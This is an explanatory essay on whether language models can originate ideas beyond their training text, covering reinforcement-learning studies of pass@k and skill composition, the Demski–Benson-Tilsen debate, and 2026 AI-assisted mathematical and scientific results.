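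A model can give a correct answer without having solved the problem. Many of these studies use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing has about a 64% chance of hitting the right number at least once in 1,024 attempts. Researchers therefore have to read the reasoning behind rare successes, or use programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests.

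Rare successes matter because trial-and-error training depends on them. In a common method, the model makes a group of $n$ attempts at each problem, and each attempt gets a score based on how it compares with the group:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

The reward $r_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If one attempt out of eight succeeds, it scores 7/8 and each failure scores −1/8, so the model learns from its failures too. But if all eight fail, every score is zero and the weights don't change. Some versions also divide the scores by how much the rewards vary, which makes no difference when every attempt fails.

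At a success rate of 0.2%, a group of eight attempts contains a success only about 1.6% of the time. The model can still learn if it sees enough problems like this one. If its success rate is one in a billion, it will almost certainly learn nothing, even though a solution is possible. Training on text therefore has to give the model some real chance of success before it can learn by trial and error.

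### Choosing among methods the model already has

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to compare base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained by trial and error, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained versions were clearly better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version within 128 attempts.

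The base model's correct answers probably weren't lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read its successful answers to the hardest contest problems it solved, and for five of the six problems they could judge, they found at least one valid line of reasoning. The same pattern appeared in programming. The base model also gave the trained version's solutions about as high a probability as solutions it was likely to write itself. They concluded that training had made the model better at finding solutions it could already reach, but had also made it stop finding some of them.

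Training a smaller model on reasoning written out by a stronger one did extend what it could solve. The smaller model beat its base model at every number of attempts the researchers tested. This fits the omission objection, since the ordinary text in pretraining had apparently left out something that written reasoning could supply. However, the stronger model had also been through trial-and-error training.

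*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026), a more controlled experiment, also found selection among existing methods. It trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to do arithmetic on an 11-hour clock numbered from 0 to 10, with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations. Others gave the operations and the result, and asked for the starting number. For example, a problem might ask which number gives 3 after adding 3 and then 1. The forward method is to combine the additions into $x + 4 = 3$ and solve for $x$. The backward method is to undo one operation at a time, so 3 − 1 is 2, and 2 − 3 takes the clock back to 10.

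The researchers taught different copies of the model one method or both, then gave them trial-and-error training on longer problems. Copies taught only the forward method leveled off at about 60% accuracy, and copies taught only the backward method at about 50%. Copies taught both reached at least 95%, because they learned to match the method to the type of problem. None of the copies taught one method developed the other, even though it would have raised their accuracy. Trial-and-error training did improve their use of the method they had been taught, but only if the practice problems were harder than their initial examples.

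Part of the apparent gain in such experiments may come from learning to format answers rather than from better reasoning. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked how a model with 1.5 billion weights changed internally during training. The strongest changes affected features for arithmetic symbols, breaks between steps and the format of the answer. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5% to 17.5%, while the share that were correct in any format changed much less. When the researchers strengthened the same features in the base model without training it, the share that were both correct and in the required format rose to 19.2%.

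They also took 29 school arithmetic problems that a related model got wrong before training and right afterward. The untrained model solved every one at least once in 64 attempts. But it was right on 23.5% of attempts, so these problems were too easy to show whether training can create a new ability. In another run, Du and colleagues continued the training for 2,000 more updates, and the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30% to about 41%. Short experiments may therefore end before much of the improvement in reasoning happens.

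### Building longer chains

Training can enable a model to solve new problems without teaching it any new steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a five-step problem. If the model gets each step right 30% of the time, and the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem only $0.3^5$, or 0.24%, of the time. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 70%, it solves the problem $0.7^5$, or about 17%, of the time.

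The researchers tested this with four invented systems of algebra, one of them based on the moves of a Rubik's Cube. The models practiced only single operations, for 100 updates, and then were tested on problems that required two to five in a row. Their success rate on these problems closely followed the product of their success rates on the separate steps, and they could solve some problems that had been practically impossible for them. The researchers consider this a new ability. But training that raised a model's average score could also make it worse at particular problems it used to solve.

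Whether the five-step example counts as a new ability depends partly on how many attempts the model gets. A model with a 0.24% success rate has about a 27% chance of solving the problem within 128 attempts, but about a 92% chance within 1,024. Yue and colleagues would probably say that a model that solved it within 1,024 attempts had the ability all along. The distinction is more meaningful for long problems. With 20 steps at 30% each, the base model would succeed about once in 29 billion attempts, too rarely for any realistic amount of sampling to find the solution. A model with 90% success on each step would solve the problem about 12% of the time.

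Longer training on more varied problems has also produced gains that repeated sampling from the original model could not match. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 updates on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the original had failed on every attempt. On some mathematics tests, though, its advantage disappeared when both models were given many attempts, as in the results of Yue and colleagues. The original model had also learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, so it had not learned from human text alone.

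### When a model has the parts but never succeeds

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the models started with different abilities. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, November 2026) proposes measuring, before trial-and-error training begins, how often the model produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out each part when told to. If complete solutions already appear often enough, training makes them more common. If the model can carry out the parts but almost never combines them, training may build a new combination, provided the model succeeds at least occasionally. If it can't carry out one of the parts, it usually needs more examples first.

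Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the result. Starting from 48213, F gives 82134, and then G gives 12134. Each test problem mixed F and G, using two to four operations in total. Qu trained several copies of each model on different examples, then gave them all the same trial-and-error training. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded before and after the trial-and-error training.

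| What the model had learned | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% |
| F and G, and 100 mixed examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% |
| F and G, and 300 mixed examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% |

The models that had learned F and G separately could carry out either operation almost perfectly, yet neither model solved a single test problem in 64 attempts. Qwen3 never improved, but Gemma did. Qu found in Gemma's training records that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was enough to start the learning. A third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, behaved like Qwen3.

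The 100 mixed examples helped Qwen a lot by giving it occasional successes to build on. In this experiment, 150 updates of trial and error were not enough without a little text that showed how to combine the parts. Starting with easy problems could also provide those successes, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such training can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

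However, testing a model on each part separately can be misleading. Models that had learned F alone, plus 300 mixed examples, still failed when Qu asked them to do G by itself. But they used G correctly inside some complete solutions, and their success rates rose from below 1% to between 17% and 40%. Listing the parts of a mathematical proof and testing a model on each would be even harder. For example, nobody knows whether the contestants lacked a part of the windmill problem's solution or only never tried the right combination.

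In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues looked for where in an answer reinforcement learning makes a difference. They ran a base model with four billion weights alongside its trained version. When the two models preferred different next tokens, they used the trained version's choice. Otherwise, they let the base model continue. They tested this and several simpler changes on 120 AIME problems.

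| How the answer was written | Correct on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |
| Base model, with the trained version's choice wherever they disagreed | 18.4% |
| Trained version alone | 19.3% |

The models chose different tokens at only about 4% of positions, but using the trained version's choices there recovered 90.5% of its advantage. Using its opening word alone recovered 35%, less than "Okay" did for Olmo on easier problems. Most of the changed tokens were ordinary words rather than obvious signs of reflection such as "Wait". Inserting "Wait" by rule made the model worse, so it evidently has to stop and check at the right points.

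This looks like selection, since the base model wrote 96% of each answer. But a single choice can redirect the rest of the answer, and the base model would not have made the same choices reliably. With 256 attempts, the base model and its trained version each solved about 61% of the problems, while the combination of the two solved 67.5%. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that training created reasoning the base model could never produce. Their result shows that the trained version's own pass@k can understate the value of what it learned, because some of its choices help most when the base model's variety is still available.

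All of this evidence comes from models with 1 billion to 35 billion weights, much smaller than the leading ones. Most of the controlled experiments ran for 100 to about 2,000 updates. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-documented model from early 2025, had 671 billion weights and went through about 10,400 updates. Companies have since expanded this kind of training and published few details. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for longer would eventually overtake its base model. The longer runs by NVIDIA and by Du and colleagues suggest that, at a larger scale, training may do more than select from what the base model can already do, but these runs are too small to settle the question.

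### Starting without human examples

Trial and error does train part of the discovery process, contrary to Benson-Tilsen's objection that "the discovery process isn't trained." A model's chain of thought can include a wrong guess, the calculation that ruled it out and a better idea, and rewarding the answer makes the whole sequence more likely. For problems with checkable answers, training on text then only has to produce a starting model that has most of the necessary parts and occasionally succeeds.

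Reaching that starting point still takes a great deal of learning from text. Suppose a short proof has 20 tokens, and a model picks each one at random from 100,000 possibilities. It would write that particular proof about once in $10^{100}$ attempts. Pretraining has to raise the odds to something like one in 500 before trial and error becomes practical. Much of this improvement comes from learning grammar and vocabulary, but some of it comes from learning which steps usually follow which.

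Some of the starting point can come from data generated by simple programs. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained models first on such data, including balanced brackets and sorted lists, and then on ordinary text or code. Training on brackets raised a small model's accuracy at finding one item in a long list from 10% to 98%. For models with up to 1.3 billion weights, adding as little as 0.1% to 0.3% of program-generated data improved later training on text, code and mathematics. In an earlier experiment, *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that such data prepared a small model for multiplication better than web text did.

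*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) reports that a model can also improve its own pretraining by generating new text from a fixed amount of human text, without a stronger model to imitate. These results show that a developer may have more efficient ways to teach the same skills, but they don't show that human text lacks them. If enough of a model's reasoning came from such sources, the omission objection would matter less in practice, but the hypothesis would gain no support.

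AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, with no human games to study. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), by David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, describes how the program started with random weights and the rules. Before each move, it explored many possible continuations, and training made its network more likely to suggest the moves that this search favored. The network also learned to predict who would win. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

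The program rediscovered opening sequences that human players had worked out over centuries, and later preferred some of its own. It also learned in a different order from people, and was slow to learn the "ladder", a simple chasing pattern that beginners learn early. In Go, therefore, a program doesn't need the results of human thinking or any record of how people reached them, including the failed attempts that are missing from text according to the omission objection.

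Go is unusually well suited to this kind of learning. Its rules are exact, so the program can simulate the consequences of any move, and each game has a clear winner. When two equally weak players meet, one of them still wins, so every game provides a reward. The program therefore learned something even from its first random games. As it improved, its opponent improved at the same rate.

Mathematics shares only some of these advantages. A computer can check a formal proof exactly, but a model has no equally weak opponent to beat, and it can fail at a hard conjecture forever without earning a reward. It can practice on easier problems first, as AlphaGo Zero in effect did, if it or its developers can find problems that lead toward the hard one. In other sciences, a laboratory check may take months and still give an ambiguous result. The concepts that Benson-Tilsen cares about most are even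 harder to reward, because people may need to work with a new concept for years before they can tell whether it was worth inventing.

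## Whether combining known ideas is enough, and what AI discoveries show

Demski thinks the concepts people have already written down might be enough for an AI system, so that it would not have to invent new ones. In his debate with Benson-Tilsen, he describes two limits that a system could approach by working only from existing text.

### Everything that follows from what people have written

The *deductive closure* of human knowledge is everything that follows logically from what people have written, in any number of steps. If one paper shows that A implies B and another shows that B implies C, then "A implies C" belongs to the closure even if nobody has read both papers. Demski thinks a system that reached this closure would answer questions better than any human expert and would arguably already be dangerous.

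The limit is higher than it sounds. Mathematicians can derive nearly all of their subject from a short list of axioms, so every theorem provable from them is already in the closure, however original the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof needs only three standard axioms and the built-in rules of Lean, the program that checked it. The Riemann hypothesis therefore always followed from a few pages of assumptions, but mathematicians failed to prove it for 167 years.

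A puzzle shows why. Take a plain grid of 8 × 8 squares and cut off two opposite corners. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighboring squares, cover the 62 squares that remain? A program could try every arrangement and find that none works. A person might instead color the grid like a chessboard, though the puzzle never mentions color. Each domino would then cover one square of each color, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. But opposite corners have the same color, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, proposed the puzzle in 1964 as a hard test for theorem-proving programs.

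Both proofs are in the deductive closure, but on a grid 100 squares wide nobody could finish the first one. If a searcher has $b$ options at each step of a proof with $n$ steps, there are up to $b^n$ possible sequences. With ten options at each step, a 30-step proof has up to $10^{30}$ sequences, while a five-step proof has at most 100,000. A good concept shortens the proof, which makes it much easier to find, but somebody has to think of the concept. Reaching more of the deductive closure may therefore require the ability that Benson-Tilsen says is missing.

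In 2025 Demski wasn't sure that models could get near this limit. When he asked one to prove a new theorem, the proof usually looked plausible but contained a basic error, such as assuming the conclusion. Newer models made the same kind of error, but it was harder to spot. Lean has since made this much less of a problem in mathematics, because it rejects the faulty step and the model can try again.

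Demski's higher limit is the *inductive closure*, which adds whatever can reasonably be generalized from existing knowledge. Let $D(S)$ be everything that follows from a set of statements $S$, and let $I(S)$ be the generalizations that $S$ supports. If $K$ is what people have written, the system starts with $C_0 = D(K)$ and repeats

$$C_{n+1} = D\big(C_n \cup I(C_n)\big)$$

Deduction from true statements gives only true statements, but generalization can go wrong. Europeans who had seen only white swans believed that all swans were white until explorers found black ones in Australia. If each generalization builds on the one before and has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are all right is only about 35%. A system that builds on its own generalizations therefore has to keep testing them, and outside mathematics that usually requires new observations, which existing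 text can't supply.

### Connecting the Dots

Demski cites *Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, as evidence that models can generalize in this way. The researchers gave a city a code name, such as "City 50337", and trained a language model on the distances between it and other cities. No training example gave the city's real name. Afterward the model could identify City 50337 as Paris and answer other questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. In another test, they trained a model on the inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name, and it could then write the function's definition. For instance, if the function turned 2 into 7 and 5 into 10, the definition would be $x + 5$. The models often failed, especially when they were smaller or the rules were more complicated.

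Benson-Tilsen replies that the model only attached a new label to Paris, a concept it already had, and that this is "not the important part". The child in his chair example, by contrast, starts without the concept. Demski complains that this sounds like god-of-the-gaps reasoning, in which people credit God with whatever science hasn't explained yet. He later decides that they disagree more about the word "creative" than about the paper.

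Benson-Tilsen is right about Paris. The functions are slightly better evidence for Demski, because the model had to assemble a definition that no training example contained. But it assembled the definition from addition and the number 5, which it already knew. The experiment shows that a model can draw a general conclusion from scattered facts. To show that a model can form a concept, researchers would need to test it on a rule that is hard to express using concepts it already has.

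### Originating an idea and copying it

Benson-Tilsen holds that someone can originate an idea that others have already had. A student who works out Pythagoras' theorem without having seen it has originated it, even though it is thousands of years old, while one who reads it in a book has copied it but may understand it just as well.

The distinction is hard to apply to a language model because it has probably read about every well-known idea. Only a new result is clear evidence that the model originated something, and even a new proof may contain one original step among hundreds of borrowed ones. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen accepts that models can combine their concepts in new ways. But he says those concepts are mostly "in the data" and don't grow or change to fit new contexts as a person's do.

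Demski worries that people will keep redefining "creative" as whatever AI can't yet do, because almost any innovation looks obvious once someone has explained it. He would rather ask separate questions, such as how well a model combines what it knows and whether it can form new concepts as it explores an unfamiliar subject. He expects larger models to get much better at combining what they know, but he expects most of the improvement in forming concepts to come from new methods.

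Benson-Tilsen made three predictions, about mathematical concepts, insightful science and learning from less data, that can now be compared with what happened. Because they were made in advance, it is somewhat harder to change the standard to fit the results.

### Riemann's zeros

The zeros of the Riemann zeta function encode how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros relevant to the primes lie on one vertical line. Before 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros are on the line. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the figure to 67.2%.

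Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the full hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, and Sumner told it to try again. Over the next day and a half, Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work. Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". The two sessions produced 31 million tokens, roughly the length of 225 books.

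Claude started from published work. In 1973 the mathematician Hugh Montgomery developed techniques for studying the spacing of the Riemann zeta function's zeros, but they relied on assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Later papers by Aryan and by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh removed the need for that assumption. Claude then combined their results with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. To do this, Claude used a formula called a quadratic form, in which zeros on the critical line give positive values and zeros off it give negative ones, and estimated the size of the positive part from two averages.

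A simpler inequality shows how two totals can put a limit on a count. Suppose $n$ of the numbers $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are positive and their sum is positive. Then

$$n \ge \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The numbers 3, 2, 2 and −1 add up to 6 and their squares add up to 18, so at least 6²/18 = 2 of them must be positive, and three are. You can use the inequality knowing only these two sums.

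According to Anthropic, the new step was to treat the positive and negative parts together, more generally than earlier work had, and the calculations that followed were of a familiar kind. This closely fits Demski's picture, because Claude found that ideas already in print could be combined. But many experts had access to the same papers. Nobody had asked Claude for this theorem, and Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that the result was further evidence that AI can do interesting research "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it".

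The proof of the full hypothesis in November took much more human guidance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who contributed what. The proof descends from an argument that Sergei Stepanov developed around 1970 for a related problem about curves. To show that a curve has few points, Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero at every one of them. If its degree is $d$, it has at most $d$ zeros, counting repeated ones. If each of the $N$ points is a zero repeated $m$ times, then

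$$mN \le d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \le \frac{d}{m}$$

The limit gets tighter the more often each zero repeats. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number, so the argument doesn't carry over to the primes.

Alpöge had been combining two very different ideas in a simplified setting, one of which was already new, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. Those ideas led them to try imitating repeated zeros with a chain of "theta lifts", each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another. Claude itself proposed making the chain $\sqrt{X}$ lifts long for a sum over the primes up to $X$. When $X$ is a million, that is 1,000 lifts in a row. Alpöge says this one line should make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and that there were tens of such moments.

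Stepanov's argument and theta lifts were both decades old, but using one to replace the missing part of the other seems new. The rest of the proof draws on an enormous amount of existing mathematics. Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, according to a very early analysis, the proof uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, which links number theory to the study of symmetry. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument used most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

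Existing text clearly contributed a great deal to this proof, but the combination of ideas was far from obvious. One expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean proof made it worth taking seriously. Forecasters had expected a proof around 2035.

The search also took months of repeated work by Claude under expert guidance, according to Torres, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. The first version of the proof had about 17 million lines. Five days after its release, according to Rubinstein, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version with about 76,000. At least 99% of the original was unnecessary, which suggests that Claude succeeded partly through persistence and that people may still find a much simpler idea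 behind the proof.

Part of the background also came from AI systems. Alpöge's timeline begins with a result related to Stepanov's method that OpenAI announced on October 6, and ends with the full proof on November 16. By late 2026, an AI system looking for ideas to combine could use very recent work by other AI systems, so its success is weaker evidence of what human text contains.

### Fluids and spheres

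Several other results of 2026 followed plans people had already drawn up. The Euler equations describe a fluid without friction, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop infinitely intense motion in a finite time. In September, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, with significant help from AI, proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Tao (2026) explained on Mastodon that the proof extended an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. This approach repeatedly adds small, rapid ripples to a flow, and the slower motion amplifies each new set until it dominates. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's earlier work needed a rougher force.

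By November, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had removed the outside force. Alpöge and Buckmaster also proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction, can break down without one. Tao says this proof followed one of the expected paths. A computer first finds an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and the proof then shows that an exact solution must exist nearby. Experts already had this plan, but nobody had managed to carry it out.

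De Toffoli and Duede (2026) report in *After Math* that Buckmaster compared the moment to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov. The comparison fits the fluid results well, since Deep Blue won by taking ideas about chess that people had given it and searching much further than Kasparov could. It fits the long chain of theta lifts less well.

Even when a model works without an expert, it may rely heavily on human mathematics. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine, Timothy Gowers said it "made use of some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but he didn't think any human should get credit for the solution. In July, Claude Fable disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, which says that certain formulas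 built from polynomials can always be reversed by other polynomials. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that the model worked alone. Disproving the conjecture takes only one counterexample, which is far easier to check than to find.

On December 4, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026). The conjecture is that a four-dimensional space that matches the ordinary sphere continuously must also match it smoothly, without any creases. The model constructed "exotic" spheres that match it continuously but not smoothly, and the main result has a proof in Lean. The concept was already known, since John Milnor discovered exotic spheres in seven dimensions in 1956, but nobody knew whether any existed in four. The six papers on the result are a day old, and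 topologists have had no time to work out how much of the construction is new.

### Proofs and concepts

Benson-Tilsen predicted a shortage of interesting concepts, but most of these achievements are proofs. Before 2026 the difference between the two might have seemed small, because a mathematician who proved a famous conjecture usually had to understand something new to do so. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) describes a common view among mathematicians that proofs were always a proxy for understanding, and a worse one when a machine can produce them without anyone understanding more. He proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations" as well as proofs.

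So the prediction about concepts looks much weaker than it did in 2025, but it has not clearly failed. If number theorists find other uses for long chains of theta lifts, Claude, working with Alpöge, will have helped to create a concept of the kind Benson-Tilsen had in mind. It may take years to find out. Mathematicians are already learning from at least one AI proof. Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Riemann hypothesis* reports that human experts have worked through an October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and that one of them called the implications "staggering".

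The prediction about insightful science has failed if mathematics counts as science. Claude found the 67.2% result with almost no mathematical guidance, and experts considered it interesting. In the debate, Benson-Tilsen also says that AI performance can have at most two of three qualities: interesting, superhuman and general. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is interesting and superhuman. It connected distant parts of number theory, which is some evidence of generality, but those parts all belong to mathematics.

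These results don't show that text alone contained the necessary procedures. The models had learned from text and then from extensive trial and error, and they could run programs, read papers and check proofs as they worked. Claude could have learned to keep going after 650 failures from histories of mathematics, or from rewards for solving hard problems. To find out which, researchers would have to take a base model, trained only on human writing, and give it the same tools and as many attempts. The small models researchers have compared this way are too weak for open problems in number theory.

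The August result weakens one practical version of the omission objection. Claude had never seen the failed attempts that mathematicians threw away, but it could produce hundreds of its own. Anthropic also published detailed transcripts of the work, so later models can train on an unusually full record of a discovery, including its dead ends, although those dead ends came from a machine.

### Where checking is slow

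The proof checker Lean can reject a wrong proof in seconds and point to the faulty step. Bisht and colleagues contrast this with the search for new battery materials, where a simulation may take hours and gives only a rough idea of whether a material is stable. Making the material can take months, and researchers then have to interpret the result. Bisht and colleagues accept that AI can make discoveries by itself in mathematics, but they don't think current systems are built to do so in the natural sciences. In the successes they examined, people had still chosen the problem, provided the data and decided what counted as success.

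A system that can't check many ideas needs its first few to be good and varied. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four companies to propose hypotheses in two natural sciences, and the models' answers tended to resemble each other. The researchers suspect that training on human preferences pushes models toward consensus. This similarity might matter little in mathematics, where a system can try 650 ideas in a session, but it is a bigger problem for a chemist who can test only five.

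A disputed discovery in biology shows how hard it can be to tell who originated an idea. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists use to edit genes. A month later, nobody knew what the enzymes did. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

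The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026) reports that Anthropic said Claude did not train on users' conversations and that the company's biology team could not read them. Anthropic's statement addresses the suspicion of copying better than the suspicion of guidance. Claude and the Copenhagen team could also have found the same enzymes independently by searching the same databases. Claude would then have originated the finding in Benson-Tilsen's sense, even though the Copenhagen team had it first.

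Either way, the agents' part of the work was recognizing a pattern in DNA sequences, which a computer can check quickly. Finding out what the enzymes do takes experiments. So far this is a much weaker counterexample to Benson-Tilsen's prediction about science than the mathematical results.

### Whether the AI literature holds the missing ideas

Demski's forecast depends more on AI research than on mathematics or biology. He thinks one of the field's main bottlenecks for 50 years has been that nobody combines the insights of separate papers into one system. He argues that a model with no creativity could remove this bottleneck, and that researchers could then test in weeks what used to take decades. He gives about a 30% chance that this would lead to strongly superhuman AI within a few more years.

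Benson-Tilsen doubts that extra time would produce the missing ideas. He says that people usually have no such ideas in a lifetime, or "1 if you're lucky", and that only a genius of historic importance has several. He compares Demski's forecast to watching carriages go from one horse to two, four and eight, and concluding that a horse-drawn carriage will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only after people invented engines.

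Benson-Tilsen agrees that AI can speed up research. He just doubts that it would do so by much more than a factor of two for the research that matters. Suppose implementation takes up a share $f$ of the time and AI makes that part $s$ times faster. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If AI implements ideas ten times faster, a field that spends 90% of its time on implementation speeds up about 5.3 times, while one that spends 20% speeds up only about 1.2 times. The speedup stays below a factor of two only if implementation takes less than about 56% of the field's time. Unless AI also learns to supply the ideas, the two men are in effect guessing at this share, $f$.

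The history of AI gives each view some support. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested many known improvements on small models, and together these accounted for less than a factor of 10. They estimated that the improvements they hadn't tested added less than another factor of 10. Most of the gain they could explain came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, with transformers.

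So one idea mattered more than dozens of others put together, as Benson-Tilsen would expect. But the transformer was largely a combination of published ideas. Researchers had introduced attention in 2014 as an addition to older networks, and in 2017 a team at Google built a network around attention and dropped the older part. Trial-and-error training for reasoning also combined a language model with a kind of reinforcement learning from the early 1990s. Benson-Tilsen could reply that neither advance is one of the ideas he means, but Demski would then have reason to repeat the complaint about moving goalposts.

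The study also points to a difficulty for Demski. The transformer's advantage over the older networks grows with the amount of computation, so small experiments understate it. A system that implemented and tested every published idea on small models might rank the most important one no higher than many lesser ones. It would need large experiments to identify the most important idea, and it couldn't run many of them.

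Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed the most to recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models of 2026 used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training, less than outsiders had usually estimated. This counts against the view that developers have only been making the same systems bigger. However, Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If he is right, developers are limited by how many experiments they can run as well as by a lack of ideas, and faster coding would not directly help with either.

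These gains in efficiency don't refute Benson-Tilsen's prediction about data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year in their use of computation. A developer can save computation without using less text, for example with a network that uses only some of its weights on each token. Training a model to learn as much as the leading models of 2025 from one three-hundredth of their text would be a different achievement, and would come much closer to how people learn.

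AI's progress in mathematics has persuaded some doubters that AI will make similar progress in AI research. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious in a debate that Patel published two weeks later, giving about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself past every human expert before 2029 and a median date of 2040 for the automation of all work.

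Patel's comparison holds only if AI research is enough like mathematics. Much of it is, since a program can measure within hours whether a change improves a small model. But a full training run takes months, and the benefits of some ideas appear only at that scale. Benson-Tilsen thinks what's missing is a learning algorithm that would let a system keep forming concepts for years, and nobody has a quick test for that.
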